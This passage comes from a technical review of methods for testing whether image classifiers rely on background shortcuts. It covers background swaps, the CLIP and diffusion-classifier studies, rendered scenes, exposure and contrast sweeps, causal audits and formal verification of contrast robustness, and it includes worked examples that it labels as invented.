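The gap was between 13 and 22 points for networks trained on a larger collection of the same nine classes, and between 6 and 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. With 4,050 test images, the margin of error on each gap is less than 2 points, so chance can't explain the gaps. Xiao and colleagues tried but could not explain why training on all of ImageNet reduces the gap. Training on finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, and using more images of the same classes made no noticeable difference. More accurate networks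 tended to have smaller gaps, even though they were also better at naming the class from the background alone.

They also searched for the most misleading backgrounds and found that, for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background did this for 52% of the non-insect objects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often. The 87.5% figure therefore describes the worst case rather than an expected failure rate. If an object appeared on 2,000 backgrounds and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of misleading the network, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 86%.

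### What the same-class swap controls for

Cutting out an object and pasting it elsewhere can cause errors even when the new background is typical. The edges may be rough, traces of the old background may remain, and the lighting may not match. Images with same-class backgrounds have these faults too, so subtracting accuracy on random backgrounds from accuracy on same-class backgrounds removes much of their effect.

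Two of the ResNet-50 networks in the ImageNet-9 study show how much this matters.

| | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-class backgrounds | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Random backgrounds | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Original minus random | 19.9 points | 20.7 points |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks would appear to depend on the background about equally without the same-class version. Switching from a background that matches the class to one that doesn't lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the network trained on the nine classes as for the other network. The other network already loses most of its accuracy when the background is replaced with another from the same class.

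The same problem affects another finding by Xiao and colleagues, that a network trained on the original images needs the background to classify about 35% of them correctly. They counted images that the network classified correctly with the original background but incorrectly with a random one, so editing faults probably caused some of these errors.

The control is imperfect because a seam may show more in the random version. A thin rim of bright sky left around a helicopter blends into another sky but forms a bright outline on tarmac, and the extra errors this causes would widen the gap. To check for this effect, the developer can compare results on random backgrounds that match the original's brightness with results on those that don't, or trim a few pixels from the edge of the mask and see whether the gap changes.

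The same-class version can also remove useful context. The vehicle class in ImageNet-9 combines 42 narrower classes, so a boat may end up on a road. Some of the drop in accuracy from original images to same-class backgrounds may come from such mismatches rather than from editing faults.

### Outlines, odd composites and lost context

The shape of a blacked-out area can reveal the label. Xiao and colleagues trained one network on images with the object's exact shape blacked out and another on images with a rectangle blacked out. On test images edited in the same way as their training images, the first scored 70.9% and the second 54.3%. A ResNet-50 trained on the larger nine-class collection scored 55.8% with blacked-out shapes and 34.0% with blacked-out rectangles. The paper's text gives the second difference as about 13 points, but its table implies about 22.

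The size of a rectangle can also help a model guess the class. A network trained only on objects against black, with no real backgrounds, still scored about 23% on the background-only images with rectangles. Xiao and colleagues avoided filling the hole with realistic pixels generated by a neural network, because such a network might put an insect in a picture of a flower.

The opposite leak occurs when the mask includes too much. If a broad strip of sky stays attached to the helicopter, part of the original background remains after every swap, and the test underestimates how much the model depends on the background. Xiao and colleagues inspected their test images and removed those in which the cut-out kept much of the old background or missed the object altogether.

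A composite may also look unlike anything in the training set. For example, a helicopter lit by overhead sun may appear in a scene photographed at dusk, at the wrong scale and without a shadow. Even a classifier that relies on rotors can fail on such a picture, so lower accuracy on composites does not by itself show that the background caused the errors. The specific wrong labels are more informative. If the classifier labels helicopters on tarmac as airliners and airliners against the sky as helicopters, damage from editing alone is an unlikely explanation.

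Removing the background can also improve accuracy. On the Waterbirds dataset, Wang and Lu report that removing the land or water background reduced accuracy on aligned images from 98.1% to 93.0% but raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 85.7%. Editing faults might explain the fall but can't easily explain the rise, which suggests that the original backgrounds had been misleading the networks in the worst group.

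Even when editing faults don't contribute to the accuracy gap, the gap shows only that the model uses the background, not that it misuses it, since the background can be legitimate evidence. Asking people to label the same composites would show how much evidence the object itself still provides. If they also fail, the swap has removed legitimate context that the task needs.

### CLIP and animals in unusual places

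CLIP models learn from pairs of images and text. They classify a picture by finding the short class description that matches it most closely, so they need no further training on those classes. Their varied training data might weaken the link between any one object and its background. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP models are more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, and that larger versions do better, though its tests also cover cues other than backgrounds.

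Swapping backgrounds lowered the accuracy of an early CLIP model from OpenAI. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), the model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The average fall is 13.4 points. If the two classes were equally common, the background gap, which is the fall in accuracy from matching to random backgrounds, would be 6.7 points, because half of the random backgrounds would still match.

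CounterAnimal tests CLIP models with ordinary photographs instead of composites. The photographs show 45 kinds of animal and come from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife. According to *SwordBench* (2026), one part of the collection shows animals in their typical habitat and the other shows them against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. The photographs have no cut-out edges, but the two parts contain different individual animals, so comparing them can show a correlation between background and accuracy but can't isolate the effect of changing the background.

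In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) examined why a mid-sized CLIP model misclassified 46.6% of the photographs with uncommon backgrounds and 32.1% of those with common ones. They grouped similar patches of each picture, hid one group at a time from the model, and measured how much the match between the picture and the predicted label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if the patches that mattered most overlapped mainly with the background.

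Only 6.2% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.3% of those on uncommon ones were background-driven by this measure. If we apply these shares to the error rates, background-driven errors rise from about 2.0% of photographs with common backgrounds to 3.4% of those with uncommon ones. That accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate between the two parts. Confusion between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah, was far more common. Differences in pose, such as those between the flamingos in the two parts, could also contribute.

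This method may underestimate the background's influence. An unusual habitat could change the model's answer from "jaguar" to "cheetah" even when the animal itself supplies most of the evidence, and Agarwal and colleagues would still attribute that error to the object. But an experiment on the same photographs also suggests that backgrounds are only part of the explanation. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with and without OCCAM, a method that isolates the object before classifying it. Without OCCAM, the difference between the two parts exceeded 5 points for every CLIP model. With OCCAM, it was still around 10 and 6 points for two large models, although isolating the object should remove most of the background's effect.

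Another problem is that the collection's makers, according to Agarwal and colleagues, used CLIP's own accuracy to sort the photographs into easy and hard. This favours groups that differ in accuracy for any reason, including pose and distance.

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a controlled image collection. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. Accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower than on the original photographs, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The comparison has no control that places objects on new backgrounds from their own class, so the average drop may include errors caused by the editing as well as by the change of background. The large differences between classes are still useful for deciding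 which ones to investigate.

### Diffusion classifiers and OpenCLIP

A diffusion model generates pictures by learning to remove noise from them, guided by a text description. It can also classify. The program adds noise to a compressed version of the picture, asks the model to predict that noise under each candidate description, and picks the description with the smallest average error

E[w × ‖ε − ε̂‖²],

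where ε is the true noise, ε̂ is the predicted noise and w is a weight that depends on the amount of noise.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares a classifier built on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. It tests both on 525 pictures from 20 classes, each with six kinds of background.

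| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Regenerated from an automatic caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Changing the background's colour lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 14.7 points, and changing the texture lowered it by 19.1. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by 5.5 and 7.4 points, although the paper's summary puts the loss at about 2. Backgrounds regenerated from the class name raised both models' accuracy, so generating a new background does not necessarily lower it.

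Fathi and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier relies far more on the background than OpenCLIP does. The colour and texture results support this less than they appear to, because OpenCLIP's accuracy started much closer to 100%. After the probit transform, which adjusts for this, altering the colour lowers accuracy by 0.64 for the diffusion classifier and 0.56 for OpenCLIP, and altering the texture lowers it by 0.77 and 0.68. The two models differ most clearly when the background is removed, which lowers accuracy by 0.48 for the diffusion classifier and 0.06 for OpenCLIP.

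A plausible explanation is that the scoring rule adds up errors over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Fathi and colleagues found that the background contributed more error than the object at every noise level in every picture that had a background. The accuracy of a classifier built on Stable Diffusion 3 also fell with the altered texture, from 42.1% to 26.7%, but that classifier was weak to begin with. The altered backgrounds were designed to be difficult rather than taken from other classes, so these results measure sensitivity to strange backgrounds and do not give a background gap.

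### Showing the object and the shortcut separately

Another test shows the classifier the object and the suspected cue in separate pictures. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. They planted one of three shortcuts in the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background photograph, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images.

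For the foreground-only input, they kept the clothing and replaced everything else with the average colour of the dataset. For the shortcut-only input, they kept the square, background or tint and removed the clothing. They then computed

foreground preference = accuracy on foreground-only inputs − accuracy on shortcut-only inputs.

For example, a network that scores 70% on the clothing alone and 40% on the background alone has a preference of 30 points for clothing. A network that scores 40% and 10% has the same preference but is worse at recognising clothes, so both accuracies need reporting.

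A ResNet-18 trained without a planted shortcut relied mainly on the clothing. When trained with the coloured square, the model did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone at all three match strengths. When trained with the background or the tint, it relied mainly on the clothing if the match was weak, and increasingly on the shortcut as the match became stronger. The pictures were simple and artificial, but the results confirm that testing with the two inputs can detect a dependence that the experimenters deliberately created.

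Dembinsky and colleagues filled the hole left by the clothing with the dataset's average colour to avoid revealing the clothing's shape. But a flat patch in the shape of a shoe can still be recognisable against a photograph, so some accuracy on background-only inputs may come from the outline. In one of their training methods, they covered the object with a circle instead, which hides the outline better.

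They also used the test to compare ways to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Training on extra pictures of the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the class, and usually increased the preference for the clothing. Penalising attribution maps that highlighted the background moved up to 14 points more of the attribution onto the clothing, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. So a map that highlights the clothing more is poor evidence that a network has stopped using its shortcut.

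The tint was the hardest shortcut to separate from the object because it also coloured the clothing. An overall change in exposure likewise affects both the object and the background, so a background swap cannot replace a test that alters the exposure or contrast of the whole picture.

### Rendering the scene instead of editing it

A developer can avoid cutting and pasting by building the scene in 3D graphics software. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that places a digital model of an object in a chosen environment, varies its position, angle and size, and runs a classifier on the resulting pictures. The software draws the object and its surroundings together, so the pictures have no seam or trace of an old background.

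One study tested a ResNet-18 on objects from 16 classes in 20 environments. Accuracy was five times as high in a factory yard as on a grey pier, and it depended much more on the environment for an orange or a lemon than for a tennis ball. The study's program can also vary several properties at once. For example, the classifier usually recognised an orange at twice its normal size, but failed at that size in one brightly lit mountain scene. Testing size and background separately would have missed this failure.

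Leclerc and colleagues placed a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst in rooms and cities, although it should have done best indoors if it relied on typical surroundings. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, which suggests that clutter made the mug harder to pick out. The background can therefore affect accuracy strongly without acting as a shortcut to the correct class. Comparing same-class backgrounds with random ones would help to distinguish shortcuts from other background effects.

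The digital objects also need testing. Against plain white, the classifier recognised the digital mug in only 13.4% of pictures, compared with 42.0% for real photographs of mugs, so the mug results may partly reflect a poor digital model. Leclerc and colleagues report that weaknesses they found in rendered scenes also appeared with physical objects, which gives some support to the method overall.

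Realistic lighting also makes it harder to test the background alone. The program lights each object with the light of its environment, so a bright sky also brightens the helicopter. To change only the background, the developer would have to keep the lighting on the object fixed, which would make the picture less realistic.

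## Testing a model under changed exposure and contrast

A sensor sweep tests whether another exposure or tone curve would make a classifier fail. A background swap can show that the classifier uses the background, but it can't show whether these changes would cause failures. In a sweep, the developer changes the exposure, contrast or tone of the test pictures in small steps and runs the same classifier on each version. Accuracy can fall for several reasons, so the developer then repeats the sweep on pictures whose backgrounds contain no information about the class.

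### Choosing the range of changes

The range of exposure and contrast changes to test should come from the devices that will supply the pictures. Cameras usually record the exposure time, aperture and ISO setting in each file, and medical scanners keep similar records. These settings alone don't determine the brightness of the stored picture, which also depends on the light in the scene and the tone curve. A developer who has the devices can measure how they differ in brightness by photographing the same grey card with each one under the same light.

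Suppose the camera that took the training pictures records a grey card as 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other cameras record it as values from 0.35 to 0.62. The exposure sweep needs gains from 0.7 to 1.24 on the stored values. If all the cameras use the conventional gamma of 1/2.2, these correspond to gains from 0.46 to 1.6 on the sensor values, or from 1.1 stops darker to 0.7 stops lighter. A chart with several grey patches would also show how the cameras differ in contrast and gamma. Testing slightly beyond both ends of the range shows whether the classifier is close to failing.

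Many benchmarks alter images at only a few preset strengths. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that this can miss failures. They drew the strength of each change at random from a continuous range, measured how much visual information the change destroyed, and plotted accuracy against that loss. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered photographs, has five preset strengths. Its brightened images covered only 59% of the scale from no loss to complete loss, and its images with one common type of noise covered 44%. Two versions of a network called NoisyMix scored almost the same on ImageNet-C's noisy images, but the newer one did better over the full range.

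Results for a background cue are better plotted against the gain or contrast factor than against visible damage to the image. A change in gain can leave every detail visible and still darken the sky enough to change the classifier's answer.

### Applying the changes

The developer should apply each change before clipping, and to raw sensor data if they are available. Darkening a stored picture can't recover clouds lost to clipping, but lowering the gain on the raw values and reprocessing them can. If the sensor itself was saturated, only new photographs taken at a shorter exposure will show the clouds, like those Baek and colleagues took for ImageNet-ES.

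The developer varies gain, contrast and gamma separately, with several pivots for contrast, and then tries combinations that the devices produce. The developer should round to whole grey levels only once, after making all the changes to a picture. The altered pictures then go through the same resizing and standardisation as pictures in normal use, because these steps may cancel some of the changes.

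### Accuracy and changed predictions by class

A single accuracy curve doesn't show which pictures the classifier gets wrong. In an invented example with equal numbers of helicopters and airliners, the classifier correctly labels 60% of helicopters and 98% of airliners at a gain of 0.7, and 99% of helicopters and 75% of airliners at a gain of 1.24. Darkening the pictures makes it mislabel more helicopters as airliners, and brightening them makes it mislabel more airliners as helicopters. We would expect this pattern from a classifier that associates bright backgrounds with helicopters, but a classifier that uses the brightness of the aircraft would also produce it if the helicopters were usually paler than the airliners.

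The developer should also count how many predictions differ from those on the unaltered pictures. If a change in gain corrects 30 predictions out of 400 and makes another 30 wrong, accuracy stays the same although 15% of the predictions have changed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure such changes with a flip probability. They alter a photograph gradually over more than 30 frames, for example by brightening it, and compute how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next. For noise, they compare each noisy frame with the clean one.

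Shen and colleagues found that, of two networks tested with noise, the one with higher average accuracy was less consistent, changing its predictions more often. Counting changed predictions doesn't require labels, so a developer can do it with unlabelled pictures from a new site.

Testing people can help show whether a change has destroyed the evidence needed to recognise an object. Shen and colleagues showed altered pictures for a fifth of a second each to 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories. If people still recognise the aircraft at a gain where the classifier fails, the picture still contains enough evidence. If people fail too, the evidence may still be there, because the three best networks were more accurate than people on pictures with very heavy noise.

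### The contrast test in ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by altering ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, including changes of brightness and contrast, each at five strengths. For each alteration, they added up a network's error rates at the five strengths and divided by the total for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50 made 71% as many errors as AlexNet under changed contrast and 57% as many under changed brightness.

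The program code shows exactly what the contrast alteration does. YAMLE, a machine learning software library, includes a version adapted from the original. For full-sized photographs, it multiplies each pixel's distance from the average of its colour channel by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The pivot is therefore the picture's own mean, m, and the mean of the altered picture is

m + c(m − m) = m.

Lowering the contrast leaves the picture's overall brightness unchanged at every strength, and no values are clipped, because a factor below 1 moves every value towards the mean. A classifier that uses only overall brightness will therefore give the same answers, except where rounding moves a borderline picture across the classifier's threshold. At the greatest strength, the range from black to white shrinks from 255 grey-level steps to about 13, which could easily make a rotor blade unrecognisable.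 The brightness-only classifier could then score higher than one that relies on the aircraft.

A classifier that uses only the background's brightness is also hard to catch by reducing contrast around the picture's mean if the background fills most of the frame. The invented threshold classifier scored 97.7% on unaltered pictures and 96.1% at a contrast factor of 0.4, and it would still score 92.7% at 0.05.

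ImageNet-C's brightness alteration would expose this classifier's shortcut, since adding 0.1 to every pixel lowers its accuracy to about 75%. However, the code only brightens pictures, so it can miss shortcuts that darkening would expose. Suppose another classifier has a threshold of 0.65, and the two classes have typical backgrounds of 0.7 and 0.1. Adding up to 0.5, the largest amount in the code, leaves both backgrounds on the correct side of the threshold, but subtracting 0.1 would put both below it.

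A developer who writes a new sweep can easily repeat the problem, because TensorFlow's standard contrast function also uses the mean of each picture's colour channels as its pivot. Adding fixed pivots, such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5, makes the sweep sensitive to overall brightness.

When exposure or contrast is changed strongly, accuracy may fall only because the object is no longer visible. *SwordBench* leaves out the strongest level of ImageNet-C for this reason.

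### Crossing the background with the gain

To tell a background shortcut apart from lost information, the developer can make four versions of each picture. Two keep the original background, and two replace it with a neutral flat grey that is the same behind every object. Each background appears once with normal gain and once with low gain. The developer replaces the background before changing the gain, so that the gain acts on the whole edited picture.

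The table gives invented results for three classifiers that distinguish helicopters from airliners.

| What the classifier uses | Original background, normal gain | Original background, low gain | Neutral background, normal gain | Neutral background, low gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly background brightness | 97% | 66% | 60% | 58% |
| The object | 95% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine detail that low gain destroys | 95% | 70% | 94% | 69% |

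The classifier that uses the background loses 31 points at low gain with original backgrounds but only 2 with neutral ones. The 29-point difference is the part of the loss tied to the background. The classifier that uses the object loses 5 points with either background. The classifier that needs fine detail loses 25 points with either, so its loss is nearly as large as the background classifier's but does not depend on the background.

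Equal losses in accuracy could mean that the pictures no longer contain the evidence or that their pixel values are unfamiliar to the model. Here, the object classifier correctly classifies 89% of the dark pictures with neutral backgrounds, so most of them still contain enough evidence to identify the aircraft.

The 29-point figure can mislead because guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy. On neutral backgrounds, the background classifier starts only 10 points above that, so its accuracy has little room to fall. The losses can instead be compared as shares of the margin above chance. The classifier loses 31 of 47 points (66%) with original backgrounds and 2 of 10 (20%) with neutral ones, so the loss is still much larger with original backgrounds.

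Since every aircraft appears in all four versions, the developer can calculate the difference for each aircraft and then average. For example, an aircraft scores 1 if low gain makes the prediction wrong with the original background but has no effect with the neutral one. Scores can range from −2 to 2. If their standard deviation is 0.67 over 400 aircraft, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.67/√400, or about 6.6 points, so chance would not explain a difference of 29 points.

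The choice of grey can also affect the result. A dark rotor is hard to see against dark grey even at normal gain, so the developer should repeat the test with several greys. Cutting and pasting can itself lower accuracy. Pasting each object onto another background from its own class, as in the ImageNet-9 tests, shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from editing.

### Estimating the effect of each camera setting

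A sweep usually changes one setting at a time, but in real photographs the settings vary together. In dim light, a camera may use a longer exposure, which blurs movement, and a higher ISO, which adds noise. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of each setting from photographs in which all of them vary.

The developer starts by drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first influences the second. For a camera, the factors might be lighting, exposure time, aperture and ISO, with arrows from lighting to exposure time and from exposure time to ISO. Arrows also lead from the settings to the picture and from the picture to the classifier's prediction. The arrows cannot form a loop.

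The average causal effect of a factor V on accuracy M, when V changes from v to v′, is

E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)].

Here "do" means setting the factor to that value in every picture while the factors that don't depend on it vary as usual. This differs from comparing the pictures that happened to have each value. Suppose 500 photographs were taken by day and 500 at dusk, and the camera used high ISO for 50 of the daytime pictures and 450 of those at dusk. A classifier gets 95% of daytime pictures right at low ISO and 93% at high ISO, and 75% and 73% of those at dusk. If we ignore the time of day, accuracy is 93% at low ISO and 75% at high ISO, an apparent loss of 18 points. Comparing pictures within each time of day gives the actual effect of ISO in this example, a loss of 2 points.

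The developer uses the graph to identify which other factors the comparison has to hold fixed. Drenkow and colleagues then train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether the classifier will be right, given the factor of interest and those other factors. For every picture, they use the forest to make one prediction with V set to v′ and another with V set to v, leaving the other factors as recorded. The estimate is the average difference between the two predictions. This requires no new photographs but does require a record of every factor that matters.

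To check the method, the researchers simulated ten imaging domains. Each had five alterations adapted from ImageNet-C and a random graph that determined how the strength of one alteration influenced that of another. They applied the alterations to ImageNet photographs and tested three networks. Because they controlled the simulation, they could set each factor directly and measure its true effect.

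In one domain, applying the first level of the contrast alteration lowered accuracy by 17.1 points for Swin-B, 22.5 for ConvNext-B and 27.2 for ResNet-50. In another, the first level of the brightness alteration changed accuracy by less than 1 point for all three. This doesn't show that contrast matters more than brightness in general, because the two domains contained different combinations of other alterations and one step of contrast may not be equivalent to one step of brightness. If the contrast alteration scaled pixel values around each image's mean, as ImageNet-C's does, it left overall brightness unchanged, so the drop is more likely to come from a loss of visible detail than from a brightness shortcut.

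Impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 29.1 points when it was the only alteration, but by 7.0 and 12.4 points in two of the simulated domains, where it was combined with other alterations. Varying one setting at a time may therefore give a wrong estimate of that setting's effect in real photographs.

The estimates differed from the true effects by an average of 0.76 to 0.91 points, depending on the network. This is accurate enough to detect the contrast effects, but the error is larger than the brightness effects. Leaving out up to four of the graph's arrows increased the average error by about 0.4 points, and adding unnecessary arrows made almost no difference.

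These tests all used simulated or rendered pictures. Drenkow and colleagues explain that public photograph collections rarely include enough information about camera settings, so the method's accuracy on real photographs is still unknown. An unrecorded factor could distort the estimates. For example, if pilots photographed helicopters mostly in mountains and the record left out the location, the effect of location could appear to be an effect of exposure.

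An average causal effect also doesn't show which part of the picture the classifier uses. A 20-point loss under low contrast could be due to a faint rotor or a changed sky. Estimating the effect separately for aligned and conflicting images would bring the method closer to the crossed test. Drenkow and colleagues mention such conditional effects as future work.

### Proving that the answer stays the same

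A sweep tests a finite number of contrast factors, and a classifier could fail between them. Formal verification can rule this out for a particular picture by proving that no contrast factor in a range changes the answer. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) tried this on an Airbus prototype in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. The network sorts small greyscale pictures, taken from aircraft on the ground, by whether they show an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It classified 85.3% of 1,342 test pictures correctly.

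The researchers applied the usual contrast formula with a fixed pivot of 0.2585. For each correctly classified picture, they added a layer to the front of the network that computes all the pixels from a single input, the contrast factor c. A program called Marabou then searched the chosen range for a value of c that leads to a different class. Because the network uses ReLUs, its outputs are piecewise linear in c, which lets Marabou cover every value in the range rather than a sample. It either finds a value that changes the class, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

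| Range of contrast factors | Pictures with a proof | Share of the 1,145 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1,103 | 96.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 839 | 73.3% |
| 0.1 to 1.9 | 241 | 21.0% |

A proof for a wide contrast range also covers every narrower range inside it, and a failure in a narrow range is also a failure in every wider range that contains it. Elboher and colleagues used this to skip 62% of the contrast checks. At the widest range, they found contrast factors that changed the model's answer for 901 pictures, and three checks remained undecided.

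Each proof applies to one picture, so it does not cover the 197 test pictures that the network already got wrong or a new photograph of the same vehicle. The formula also does not clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. With a factor of 1.5, a white pixel becomes 1.37 and a black one −0.13, whereas a camera would store 1 and 0. For raised contrast, the proof may therefore cover a picture that no camera would produce and omit the clipped version that a camera would store.

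A stable answer also doesn't show which evidence the network used. With the pivot at 0.2585, the invented threshold classifier labels a background of 0.6 "A" at any contrast factor above 0.71, and a background of 0.4 "B" at any factor below 1.71. A verifier would prove both answers stable for factors from 0.8 to 1.2, even though the classifier never uses the object.

A proof of stability can still exclude some rules. Elboher and colleagues also tested brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel. Of the 1,097 pictures whose analysis finished, 958 were proved stable for all shifts between −0.5 and 0.5. A rule that only compared overall brightness with a single threshold could not be stable over that range for pictures on both sides of the threshold. But a rule based on the difference in brightness between object and background could be, because a shift leaves that difference unchanged.

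The layer added for the brightness test shifts every pixel by the same amount. Connecting the shift only to the background pixels would test the background more directly. A proof would then show that no uniform change in background brightness within the range alters the network's answer for that picture, but the network might still rely on the background's colour or texture.

### Retesting after training on altered pictures

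When a sweep finds a failure, adding pictures with changed exposure or contrast to the training set can raise the score on the next sweep without removing the model's dependence on the background.

Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the alterations in their benchmark, because they want it to measure how networks handle alterations they have not seen. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not make a network robust to other kinds. After Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on about 12,000 altered pictures, its average accuracy across all levels of severity rose from 43% to 58% for frost and from 47% to 65% for a frosted-glass effect. These gains do not show which evidence the network used to classify the pictures.

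Some contrast changes leave a brightness cue intact during training. RStudio's *layer random contrast* describes a training step for Keras, a neural network library, that randomly changes each picture's contrast around the mean of each colour channel. Unless pixel values are clipped, overall brightness stays the same and predicts the label as well as before. Because this step can make faint parts of the object harder to see, it may even lead the network to rely on brightness.

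Training with random gains makes absolute brightness a less reliable cue, but a network can use relative brightness instead. In the invented pictures, the object has a brightness of 0.3 and the backgrounds average 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Suppose that, after training with random gains, the network answers A whenever the background is more than 5/3 times as bright as the object. A gain multiplies both brightnesses by the same factor, so the network's accuracy is 97.7% at every gain that doesn't clip the picture, even though it still relies on the background. A gamma of 1.5, which the developer kept out of training, lowers its accuracy to 83.4%.

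The crossed test can also be misread after retraining, because a classifier can lose little accuracy at low gain and still depend on the background. Suppose the background classifier now scores 97% at normal gain and 94% at low gain on the original backgrounds, and still scores 60% and 58% on the neutral ones. Low gain lowers accuracy by 3 points on the original backgrounds and 2 on the neutral ones, so only 1 point of the loss is tied to the background. But replacing the background at normal gain still lowers accuracy by 37 points. The classifier will probably handle the darker camera's images but still get a helicopter on tarmac wrong. Retesting should therefore include the sweep, the background swap, and at least one change of tone or contrast that the developer left out of training.
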